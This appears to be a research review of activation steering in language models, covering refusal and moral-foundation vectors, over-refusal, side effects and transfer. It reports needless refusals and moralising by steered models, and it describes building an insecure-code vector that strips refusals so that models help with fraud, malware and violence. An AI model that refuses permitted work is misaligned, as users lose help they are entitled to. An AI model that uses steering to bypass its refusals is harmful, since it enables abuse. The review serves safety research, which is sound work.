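The clearest rates before and after steering come from Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*. They built a refusal vector by contrasting refusals of harmful prompts with compliant answers to them, and added it to two instruction-trained models. They then tested the models on 318 harmless requests from a benchmark called FalseReject and 320 harmful ones from another called HarmBench:

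| Model | Harmless: full answer | Harmless: partial answer | Harmless: refused | Harmful: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 56.3% | 39.0% | 4.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 38.4% | 50.0% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 43.7% | 12.9% | 43.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal vector | 39.0% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 15.3% |

The vector more than halved the number of harmful requests that Qwen accepted, but it also cut Qwen's full answers to harmless requests by 18 percentage points. Refusals account for 7 of those points and partial answers for the other 11, which a count of refusals would have missed. In Llama, nearly all the lost full answers became refusals. The choice of model affected refusals of harmless requests more than steering did, since unsteered Llama already refused 43% of them and unsteered Qwen refused fewer than 5%.

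Building the vector from a different kind of refusal does not prevent needless refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built vectors from 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal. Some prompts were hateful or criminal, and others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model could not do. The vectors were clearly different, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet with every vector, refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose together toward 100% as the steering strength increased. The vectors differed in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting the question.

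These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Joad and colleagues chose 200 test prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmless ones and half of the harmful ones. This probably left many prompts close to the point where the model's decision changes. But *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that adding refusal directions made models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept, more so in Llama than in Qwen or Gemma.

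None of these vectors represents a moral value, so the results do not show that a care or fairness vector would cause needless refusals. But a vector can change refusals without being built to, so moral vectors need their own tests. When Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen towards corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction and shutdown, the share of harmful requests it accepted rose from 28.7% to 45.0%.

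### Vectors for moral foundations

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for the five moral foundations on both harmless and harmful requests. They built the vectors from pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, written by a language model. The sentences in each pair begin the same way, for example "At the animal shelter", but one continues with a virtuous act and the other with a wicked one. The vector for each foundation is the average activation for the virtuous sentences minus the average for the wicked ones, at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

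To check that the vectors worked, Hu and colleagues had the model continue neutral openings such as "When the elderly woman dropped her groceries". GPT-5 then classed each continuation as virtuous, wicked or neutral. The table gives the share of virtuous ones at different steering strengths:

| Foundation | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 81% | 90% |
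| Authority | 17% | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 66% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 69% | 61% |

The vectors clearly affected written text, although loyalty was already past its peak at +2.

Hu and colleagues then measured refusals on XSTest and compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench. Adding a single foundation's vector, or the average of all five, made the model refuse somewhat fewer harmless requests and comply with somewhat fewer harmful ones. They attribute the limited gains partly to conflicts between foundations. For example, a son who kills the man who robbed his mother shows loyalty to his family but violates care, so a loyalty vector might make the model more approving of the revenge.

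Their adaptive method adjusts the vectors to each request. A classifier reads the activation and estimates the probability that it expresses each foundation's vice. The weight of that foundation's vector is

max(0, probability − 0.2) × base strength.

If the classifier gives "violation of care" a probability of 0.5, for example, the method adds the care vector at 0.3 times the base strength. If the probability is 0.2 or less, it does not add the vector. With this method, needless refusals on XSTest fell to 2.00%, about 5 of the 250 requests, and the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell to 19.66%. Hu and colleagues call the unsteered rates relatively high but give them only in a chart, so we know the final rates more precisely than the size of the improvement.

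The paper's explanation is that the method can tell harmful intent from sensitive words, but the formula suggests another. If no vice has a probability above 0.2, the model runs unsteered and should refuse the harmless request as before. The improvement must therefore come from harmless requests in which the classifier wrongly detected a vice, where adding virtue vectors made the model more willing to help. The vectors may represent helpfulness more than avoidance of dangerous subjects, because both sentences in each contrast pair share a setting and the virtuous one often describes helping somebody.

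The benefit probably has a limit. When Hu and colleagues lowered the threshold below 0.2, needless refusals increased. A lower threshold steers more requests and steers each one harder. With a threshold of zero, the care vector in the example would get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The experiment does not separate these two changes, so it can't show how strong moral steering must be before it causes needless refusals.

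The results are also likely somewhat too favorable. Hu and colleagues say they chose the threshold by inspecting the classifier, but they also compared thresholds on the same two benchmarks, and 0.2 did best on both. The refusal tests covered only one model.

### Vectors for ethical theories

Xu and Sun found that steering with their Kantian and utilitarian vectors left refusals unchanged at alphas of 1.5 and 3.

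This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the prompts were moral dilemmas that gave the models little reason to refuse, and none was chosen for sounding dangerous while being harmless. The steering was also mild, especially in Qwen, and the vectors mostly encoded a general request to apply a theory, which has no obvious connection to refusal.

The two studies used different vectors, strengths and prompts, so their results are compatible. Together they show that moral steering doesn't always cause over-refusal, but not that it rarely does. The larger moral-steering experiments can't show how often it happens either. For example, the questionnaire that Yu and colleagues used gave the models no way to refuse.

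### Steering against over-refusal

Subtracting a refusal vector should reduce needless refusals, but subtracting it for every request would also weaken justified ones. SCANS was an early attempt to solve this by choosing whether to add or subtract the vector for each request. Cao and colleagues built the vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. For each new request, they appended an agreeable word such as "Sure" and recorded how the activation changed. They added the vector if the change resembled the average change for harmful requests and subtracted it otherwise.

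In one example from the SCANS paper, a user asks how to kill the lights in a room. Llama 2 7B apologised and refused to help harm living things, "including lights in a room". With SCANS, it explained how to turn the lights off.

In that model, refusals of safe XSTest requests fell from 58.0% to 9.2%, while refusals of unsafe ones fell from 100% to 93.5%. That is about 122 fewer needless refusals and 13 more unsafe requests accepted. The tradeoff was worse in Vicuna 13B, which refused fewer safe requests to begin with. There, SCANS removed about 19 needless refusals and let through 9 more unsafe requests. Across four models, needless refusals on XSTest fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points.

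Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They included harmful requests followed by refusals among the examples of desired behaviour, so that the vector would not simply encourage compliance. The table shows the results for the ordinary difference of averages. PHTest contains harmless requests like those used to build the vectors, and OR-Bench contains ones from a different source. The safety score is another model's rating of how harmless the answers to harmful requests were.

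| Model | PHTest requests accepted | OR-Bench requests accepted | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 43% → 58% | 0.97 → 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 52% → 86% | 0.88 → 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 64% → 95% | 0.95 → 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 35% → 54% | 0.92 → 0.96 |

All four models accepted more harmless requests, including those from the new source, and three lost little or no safety on ordinary harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé also found that steered models were less robust to misuse. Not every method worked on new requests. One method, which trained the vector directly on example answers, raised Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance by 4 points on PHTest but lowered it by 21 points on OR-Bench. An operator who checked only familiar requests would have missed that over-refusal had worsened on new ones.

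OPIUM starts from the opposite end, with a vector that increases refusals, and tries to remove its effect on harmless requests. Aravindan and colleagues adjusted the vector step by step to minimise the sum of two errors, measured at a later layer:

- on harmful prompts, the distance from the activations that the original refusal vector produces
- on harmless prompts, the distance from the activations of the unsteered model, multiplied by a chosen weight.

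They kept the vector's length fixed. The result is still a single vector, so the operator does not need to classify each request.

Qwen fully answered 56.3% of harmless requests without steering, 38.4% with the original vector and 61.3% with the adjusted one. It accepted 32.5% of harmful requests without steering, 14.1% with the original vector and 27.5% with the adjusted one. The adjusted vector therefore avoided over-refusal but lost almost three-quarters of the original vector's safety gain.

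The Llama results give less evidence that the adjusted vector is better. The original vector reduced full answers by 4.7 points and harmful compliance by 10 points, while the adjusted one reduced them by 2.7 and 5 points. Adding the original vector at about half strength might have had much the same effect.

### Does steering make models preach?

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring preaching. They steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters along 11 behaviours, including willingness to use physical force and support for average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average well-being. A language model then scored steered and unsteered answers from 0 to 2 on 26 features of the writing.

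Two of those features come close to preaching. "Ethical stance" is how strongly a text judges something morally right or wrong, and "prescriptiveness" is how far it tells the reader what to do. Adarsh and colleagues tested whether the scores agreed with a human reader's on which way steering had changed each feature in 120 pairs of answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and generally required at least 0.41. Ethical stance reached 0.35 and prescriptiveness only 0.04, so they dropped both.

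They kept "evaluative language", with a kappa of 0.49, and found that steering raised it in some combinations of model and behaviour and lowered it in others. But this feature covers any judgment of good or bad, so praise for a recipe would count. Even a reliable score for ethical stance would not have shown whether steering causes needless preaching, because some of the questions asked for a moral opinion, such as whether violence in a just cause is sometimes necessary.

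Refusal rates can't substitute for a measure of preaching, because preaching can increase while refusals fall. Hu and colleagues print a few answers that illustrate this. Unsteered, their model refused to explain chokes in judo, a legitimate part of the sport. With adaptive steering, it named specific techniques but first remarked that choking is "considered a serious act". When asked a nonsensical question about why llamas may not share an aeroplane with white people, the steered model pointed out that llamas are animals, then added that such a statement could be seen as hate speech. Both answers count as improvements on XSTest because the model no longer refuses. These examples can't show how often such remarks occur, or whether the moral vectors caused them. To find out, researchers would need to give the same model harmless practical requests without steering, with a moral vector and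 with a random vector, then count the moralising passages in the answers it doesn't refuse.

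## Which other attitudes and behaviours shift?

Steering along a moral direction can change a model's answers about values in general, and in one model it also increased social bias. The model's stated politics shift very little, and in no consistent direction. Vectors built for other purposes have caused larger changes. Removing a model's refusals makes it more sycophantic, and a vector taken from a model trained to write insecure code makes the original model help with many kinds of harmful request.

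### From moral foundations to values and politics

Yu and colleagues tested whether steering a model from one moral foundation towards another also changes its answers to questions that are not about the foundations. They made a new vector by subtracting the average activation for authority scenarios from the average for care scenarios. Adding it pushes the model away from authority, one of the theory's "binding" foundations, and towards care, an "individualizing" one. Their ordinary care vector was unsuitable because it contrasts care with social convention instead of a binding foundation.

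The researchers gave all 14 models two further tests at relative steering strengths from −0.20 to 0.20. The first was a 21-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, with each item rated from 1 to 6. The second was a single question about political position, from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). They predicted that adding the vector would raise universalism (concern for all people) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), and lower tradition, conformity and conservatism.

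The table shows the change in points at a relative strength of 0.20, calculated from their fitted lines. A negative number in the last column means a more liberal answer.

| Model | Universalism | Benevolence | Tradition | Conformity | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.24 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
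| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | +0.18 | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Across the 14 models, these four values moved in the predicted direction in 43 of 56 cases, or 77%. The political answer did so in only four models, became more conservative in six, and did not move in the other four. According to the paper's main text, steering recovered the known link between the binding foundations and conservatism, but the political results do not support this. The largest political shift, in Qwen2.5-7B-Base, was only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale.

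Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that instruction training suppresses statements about the model's own politics. The second explanation fits the four models whose answers did not shift, all instruct versions, but not the four base models whose answers became more conservative.

The results for values are better, but a slope of +0.001 counts as a success in the total of 43. Yu and colleagues also measured each value relative to the model's average rating, so when some values rise, others must fall. They reported no random control for this test. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect on values in most of these models and no dependable effect on politics.

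### Is a political shift a side effect?

People who put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative, as Jesse Graham and colleagues reported in 2011. If the same pattern holds in language models, steering a model towards authority should make it more conservative too.

Spillover is any change in behaviour that the vector was not meant to cause, even a predictable one. An operator who wants a customer-service model to sound more caring does not want its politics to change, even if a psychologist would expect that. But a researcher who wants to simulate people with a certain moral outlook might want the political change too.

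The values questionnaire is a less clear case. The authority foundation already includes respect for traditions, so when a push away from authority lowers the tradition score, this questionnaire is partly measuring the intended effect again. Political position is further from what the vector represents. It correlates with concern for authority among people, but that could be due to upbringing or the company they keep. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making someone care less about authority would change their politics, and it is even weaker evidence about a language model.

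To show that moral content caused a political shift, researchers would also need to rule out that the shift was an accidental effect of the intervention. Such effects have occurred in a broader set of experiments with other targets.

### Many behaviours measured at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on many others. Their main models were the instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They had five main targets:

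- removing refusals of harmful requests
- reducing intrinsic hallucination, in which a model goes against a text it has been given
- reducing extrinsic hallucination, in which it invents facts
- reducing implicit bias, such as stereotyped answers about people
- reducing explicit bias, which they measured as agreement with toxic statements about groups.

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods. Three add a vector, as most of the moral studies do. The other two, DIM and ACE, remove the part of the activation that lies along the vector, and ACE then adds back a fixed baseline amount. For each method, they discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then chose the remaining settings that best achieved the target on validation questions.

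A number called entanglement summarises the side effects. It is the square root of the average squared change in the scores that were not targets. If four such scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, the entanglement is √(400/4), or 10. A plain average would be 5, so entanglement gives extra weight to large changes.

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models. The figure in brackets is the share of the squared change that was for the worse.

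| Behaviour measured | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | 	target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Refusal of harmful requests | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
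| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The social behaviours are sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits, and befriending users to keep them talking. They changed most when Siu and colleagues removed refusals, and almost all of the changes were for the worse. Reasoning hardly changed, whatever the steering targeted, which matches the small losses on knowledge tests from weak moral steering.

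Of 990 scores, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 did not change. The harmful changes were also larger, and made up 84.3% of the total entanglement.

These averages probably understate the side effects of successfully removing refusals, because they include all five methods and only two worked well. On the validation requests, DIM and ACE made the models comply with 54 to 80% of harmful requests, but the other three methods never got above 7%. The largest falls were 76% for a social behaviour and 26% for moral judgment. Removing refusals severely worsened Llama's moral judgment but barely affected Qwen's.

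The clearest case of spillover is political. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' choices between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions, with effects ranging from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. When the target was intrinsic hallucination (contradicting a given text), Gemma moved left and Llama moved right, though nothing about the target would lead us to expect either shift. A political shift after moral steering could be just as accidental, so Yu and colleagues' test needed a random control.

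Siu and colleagues measured these political shifts by comparing the probabilities of the two permitted options, because about two-thirds of Llama's written answers to the political questions under steering were neither option. Users, who see only the written answers, might therefore not notice the shifts.

Side effects can also differ between two vectors with the same target. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while the CAA vector increased it. An operator therefore has to test each vector for side effects, even if another vector with the same target has already been tested.

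The study is limited because it cut written answers off at 64 tokens and had no random control among its five methods. Language models scored the social behaviours, and their agreement with human readers averaged 0.71 (kappa), so small differences in those scores mean little.

### Steering towards moral judgment

Siu and colleagues also steered the same three models towards the morally correct answer to short ethical dilemmas, which is the part of their study closest to moral steering. Qwen hardly improved, Gemma improved moderately, and Llama's score rose by up to 21.2%.

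In Llama, ACE and CAA also reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. Siu and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a more moral model should presumably be less prejudiced. They do not report this pattern for PCA, which also worked well on Llama, so the added bias may come from particular vectors rather than from moral steering in general.

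Siu and colleagues built their vectors from correct and incorrect answers, so this one may represent a readiness to pass judgment as much as the concern for others that its name suggests. The stereotype test often describes an ambiguous situation in which the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell who did something. A model more ready to judge might name a culprit instead. The study did not test this explanation.

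### When a bias score improves for the wrong reason

A better score on a target behaviour does not guarantee that the behaviour changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop study of social bias, compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

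An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher scores a model by the share of its answers that contradict a stereotype:

| Kind of answer | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the stereotype | 50% | 60% |
| Contradicts the stereotype | 30% | 36% |
| Unrelated to the stereotype | 20% | 4% |

The rise in the score from 30% to 36% is misleading, because stereotyped answers also become more common and the ratio between the two kinds is still five to three. Steering has only removed answers unrelated to the stereotype. Reporting all three rows would show this.

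The study's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning crowds a model's activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap and steering becomes less precise. This hypothesis matters for moral steering because most models in the moral studies are instruct versions, which have been fine-tuned.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect. They built the vector as follows:

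1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 6,000 programming requests with insecure code as the answers.
2. Give the same requests, without the answers, to both the original model and the copy, and record their activations.
3. Subtract the original's activations from the copy's, and average the differences over tokens and then over requests.
4. Add three times the result to the original model at two to four neighbouring layers, while it reads the prompt and writes its first three tokens.

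The vector therefore represents what bad training changed inside the model, whereas moral vectors come from a contrast between good and bad conduct.

Cao, Lou and colleagues then gave six models 613 harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. They counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. The unsteered models gave such answers to at most 4.3% of requests on either benchmark.

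| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

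Steering did more harm than the fine-tuning the vector came from, perhaps because it added three times the average difference. In one case, a user who had arrived two hours late at a hair salon wanted help inventing a discrimination claim against it. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B declined, but the steered model laid out a plan.

The smaller gaps in the table are uncertain because, for Qwen3.5-27B at the same strength and layers, the paper gives a StrongREJECT rate of 23.3% in its main results and 33.6% in its comparison of layers.

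### How broad was the bad behaviour?

Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers covered all 16 of the benchmarks' categories, including disinformation, malware, fraud and violence. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice also increased harmful answers.

Cao, Lou and colleagues tested their steered models only on harmful requests, so their experiment shows only that the models stopped refusing such requests across many subjects. Betley and colleagues distinguish this sort of failure from emergent misalignment. Their fine-tuned models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions about power or society. Cao, Lou and colleagues did not test whether steered models also behave this way.

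The main control was a vector made in the same way from a model trained on secure code. It produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent, so training on programming examples is not enough to make a harmful vector. However, the secure-code model itself answered 9.9% and 15.0% of the harmful requests on the two benchmarks, so its vector did not capture whatever had weakened the model's refusals.

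This control is incomplete because Cao, Lou and colleagues did not scale the two vectors to the same length. If insecure code changed the activations more than secure code did, its vector also pushed the model harder. Testing a random vector of the same length would help to separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of its length. This test matters because, as Cao, Lou and colleagues note, Anton Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random vectors can make models comply with harmful requests.

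The amount of harm also depended sharply on strength. When Cao, Lou and colleagues steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the results on StrongREJECT were:

| Alpha | Harmful and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

The number of harmful answers falls at the end because the model becomes incoherent, not safer, with only four of the 313 answers coherent at an alpha of 5. The earlier rise is more worrying for an operator, since a test at an alpha of 1 would have found one harmful answer, and a test at 2.5 would have found 117.

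### Could a vector for good conduct do this?

Cao, Lou and colleagues built their vectors from deliberately harmful training and say that not every direction causes broad misalignment, so their result does not show that a care or fairness vector would. In the nearest direct evidence, Hu and colleagues' moral-foundation vectors made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with slightly fewer harmful requests.

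The result is more relevant to an operator who subtracts a moral vector, for example to make a model less preachy. Subtracting the vector pushes the model away from good conduct, and the insecure-code vectors can weaken refusals on many subjects despite their narrow origin. Nobody has shown that subtracting a moral vector does the same, but testing the model on harmful requests would be a sensible precaution.

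Steering a model toward a desirable behaviour can also have harmful side effects. In one of Siu and colleagues' settings, steering Llama-3.1-8B against intrinsic hallucination left it partly willing to answer harmful requests, much more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgment. The vector was meant only to keep the model faithful to the text it was given.

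## Does a moral vector work in situations it was not built from?

A moral vector usually works on new examples of the kind that produced it, and often in related moral domains. It works less reliably on a new dataset. In the main test of this, steering worked in both directions in five of eight models and had the opposite of the intended effect in another. Even when the average effect is right, steering can push a sizeable minority of individual answers the wrong way. It is still unknown whether a moral vector from one language can steer a model in another.

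Tests of transfer differ in how far they move from the contrast set:

1. New examples of the same kind. Researchers build the vector from some dilemmas and test it on others from the same collection. Most moral-steering studies do this, including Sauter and Schirmer's.
2. New moral domains. A vector from decisions about fairness and honesty, for example, has to work on decisions about helping. La Cava and Tagarelli tested this, and Che and Wu ran a similar test with pairs of conflicting values.
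3. A new dataset or question form. La Cava and Tagarelli also tried their vectors on a separate collection of stories, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, changed the instructions around each question. Yu and colleagues went from scenarios to a questionnaire, but they chose the layer on that same questionnaire.
4. A new language. Hu and colleagues compared English and Chinese, but only for reading moral content from activations.

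### New domains and a new dataset

La Cava and Tagarelli's benchmark contains decisions from four domains: helping others, fairness, honesty about property, and responsibility for work. They left out one domain at a time, built the past-conduct vector from the other three, and used it to steer decisions in the one left out. When they pooled the four rounds at a relative strength of 0.10, adding and subtracting the vector both had the intended effect on the probability of the moral action in seven of the eight models. The size of the effect depended on which domain was left out.

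This is a fairly limited test of transfer, because the layer was chosen using all four domains and the domains share a structure. Every decision offers three actions on a single scale from selfish to generous, such as returning all, half or none of a mistaken credit. A vector that represents only giving something up would therefore pass. The result shows that the vector is not tied to one subject, such as money or favours, but it is weaker evidence about moral questions with a different structure.

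The separate dataset, Moral Stories, is a larger change. Each of its human-written items states a norm, a situation, a character's goal and two actions, one of which follows the norm. In one item, the norm is that cheating in a school exam is bad, and the character can study all night or hide note cards in his sleeve. La Cava and Tagarelli used 200 items and kept each model's vector and layer. They recalculated only the usual length of the activations, a step that doesn't require knowing the right answers.

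The table shows the change in the moral action at a relative strength of 0.10. If steering works, adding the vector gives positive numbers and subtracting it gives negative ones.

| Model | Added, points | Subtracted, points | Added, log odds | Subtracted, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.6 | +0.4 | +0.70 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +5.0 | −8.8 | +1.15 | −1.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.46 | −0.44 |
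| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | −6.4 | +4.63 | −2.86 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +1.7 | −2.1 | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Ministral 8B | +3.9 | −29.3 | +1.03 | −2.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +4.48 | −7.96 |

Steering worked in both directions in five models when measured by probability: Gemma 2 9B, the two Llamas, OLMo 2 7B and Ministral. In four of those five, the moral vector also beat the vector for pleasant events in both directions. Steering also worked in a sixth model, Qwen, when measured by log odds. But Llama 3.2 3B counts as a success with changes of only 0.1 and 0.3 points, which no user would notice.

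OLMo 2 1B's vector worked in both directions on the original decisions, but on Moral Stories both effects reversed, and both reversals are statistically clear. Subtracting Ministral's vector lowered the moral choice more than twice as much on Moral Stories as on the original decisions. An operator therefore can't assume that a strength chosen on one set of dilemmas will have a similar effect on another.

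### From one conflict of values to another

Che and Wu fitted one direction to each of their ten pairs of conflicting values, then used each direction to steer answers for all ten pairs. They measured the swing, which is the gap in judged outcome between steering towards the first value and steering towards the second. Of the 90 combinations of a direction with a pair other than its own, 86% produced a swing of more than 10 points towards the intended value.

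They also built directions for a pair without using any answers to that pair. They estimated a single shared axis from the other pairs and gave each value a position on it. If privacy lies further along the axis than autonomy, steering forwards should favour privacy. Over eight pairs, these directions produced an average swing of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

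The steering transfers strongly, but it may rely on a quite simple distinction. It follows nearly the same axis for every pair of values, and only the direction along that axis depends on the pair. Seven of the eight pairs set a protective value, such as privacy or harmlessness, against helpfulness or the user's autonomy, so the axis could mostly represent protecting people versus doing what the user wants. The effect was small for the remaining pair, honesty against wellbeing, in which both values are protective.

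In the five models Che and Wu examined, the nine pairs of values that involve helpfulness or autonomy had cosines of 0.33 to 0.65 with the shared axis, while pairs of two protective values had cosines no larger than 0.32. When Che and Wu used the first ten pairs to predict the order of other values, they got the order wrong for honesty and privacy and for fairness and privacy. Their steering tests did not include these additional pairs. The axis still predicted most outcomes after they removed the refusal direction, so it does not just represent refusal. But an operator facing a conflict between fairness and privacy has little reason to expect a vector from another conflict to help.

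### How an average hides reversed cases

All the results so far are averages, and an average can improve while many individual cases get worse. Suppose a researcher tests a care vector on 100 dilemmas of two kinds. In the first kind, helping someone takes only effort. In the second, helping means breaking a serious promise, and the researcher counts keeping the promise as the moral choice.

| Kind of dilemma | Number | Moral choice before | Moral choice after | Change |
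|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping costs effort | 70 | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Helping breaks a promise | 30 | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 63% | 72.5% | +9.5 points |

The researcher would correctly report an average gain of 9.5 points. A narrow confidence interval would not reveal the reversed cases, because it describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of the cases. Now suppose an operator uses the same vector where 60% of the dilemmas involve a promise. The average change becomes 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 15, or −1 point. A vector that reverses some cases in one test can therefore fail to transfer to a setting where those cases are more common.

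On Moral Stories, adding the vector raised Qwen's average log odds by 4.48, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 88, yet the average probability fell by half a point. If the odds had risen on every question, the average probability would have risen too, so steering must have pushed some answers the wrong way. The average log odds can still rise in this case because large increases on questions where Qwen was already nearly certain can outweigh the reversals.

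When La Cava and Tagarelli chose a layer, they required at least two-thirds of the selection items to move in the intended direction, so that the average would not depend on a few cases. Up to a third could still move the other way.

Tan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024, when most studies reported only averages. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to steer Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 multiple-choice datasets about personality, opinions and risky behaviour. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the intended answer. A flat line means the vector had no effect, and a downward slope means it had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, nearly half the questions had a downward slope.

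The answer format explained part of this variation. In some datasets, steering worked better when the intended answer was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters when they built the vectors. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They also tested the vectors after adding instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt. Vectors that worked with the original prompt mostly still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice, because operators usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

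In a later study, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 of these datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, so better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem.

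This count includes any fall in the preference for the intended answer, even if the model's final choice stays the same, so a reversal on a third of questions does not mean that a third of answers got worse. These datasets also mostly concern an assistant's personality and opinions. The main moral-steering studies report only average effects, so the share of reversed cases for a care or fairness vector is unknown.

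### Predicting where steering will fail

Some datasets are easier to steer than others, and Braun and colleagues found two warning signs in the examples used to build the vector. The first is that the differences in activation for single questions point in different directions. Steering works better when they point roughly the same way as their average, which is the vector.

Suppose two questions give the difference vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. Two other questions give (1, 3) and (1, −3), which are just as long. Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. This second average leaves out most of the difference between the two answers to each of those questions.

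The other warning sign is overlap along the vector between the activations for intended and unintended answers. Steering tends to have a large and consistent effect when these activations form two distinct groups, and a smaller, more often reversed effect when the groups overlap.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, makes a shortage of examples a less likely cause. In most datasets, a vector built from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun concludes that some behaviours do not correspond to a single straight direction. Fairness might be one of them, because if it means equal shares in one dilemma and reward for effort in another, the average of the two could fit neither. But the thesis studied only vectors built from averages, in one model and with multiple-choice questions, and its explanation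 is inferred from correlations.

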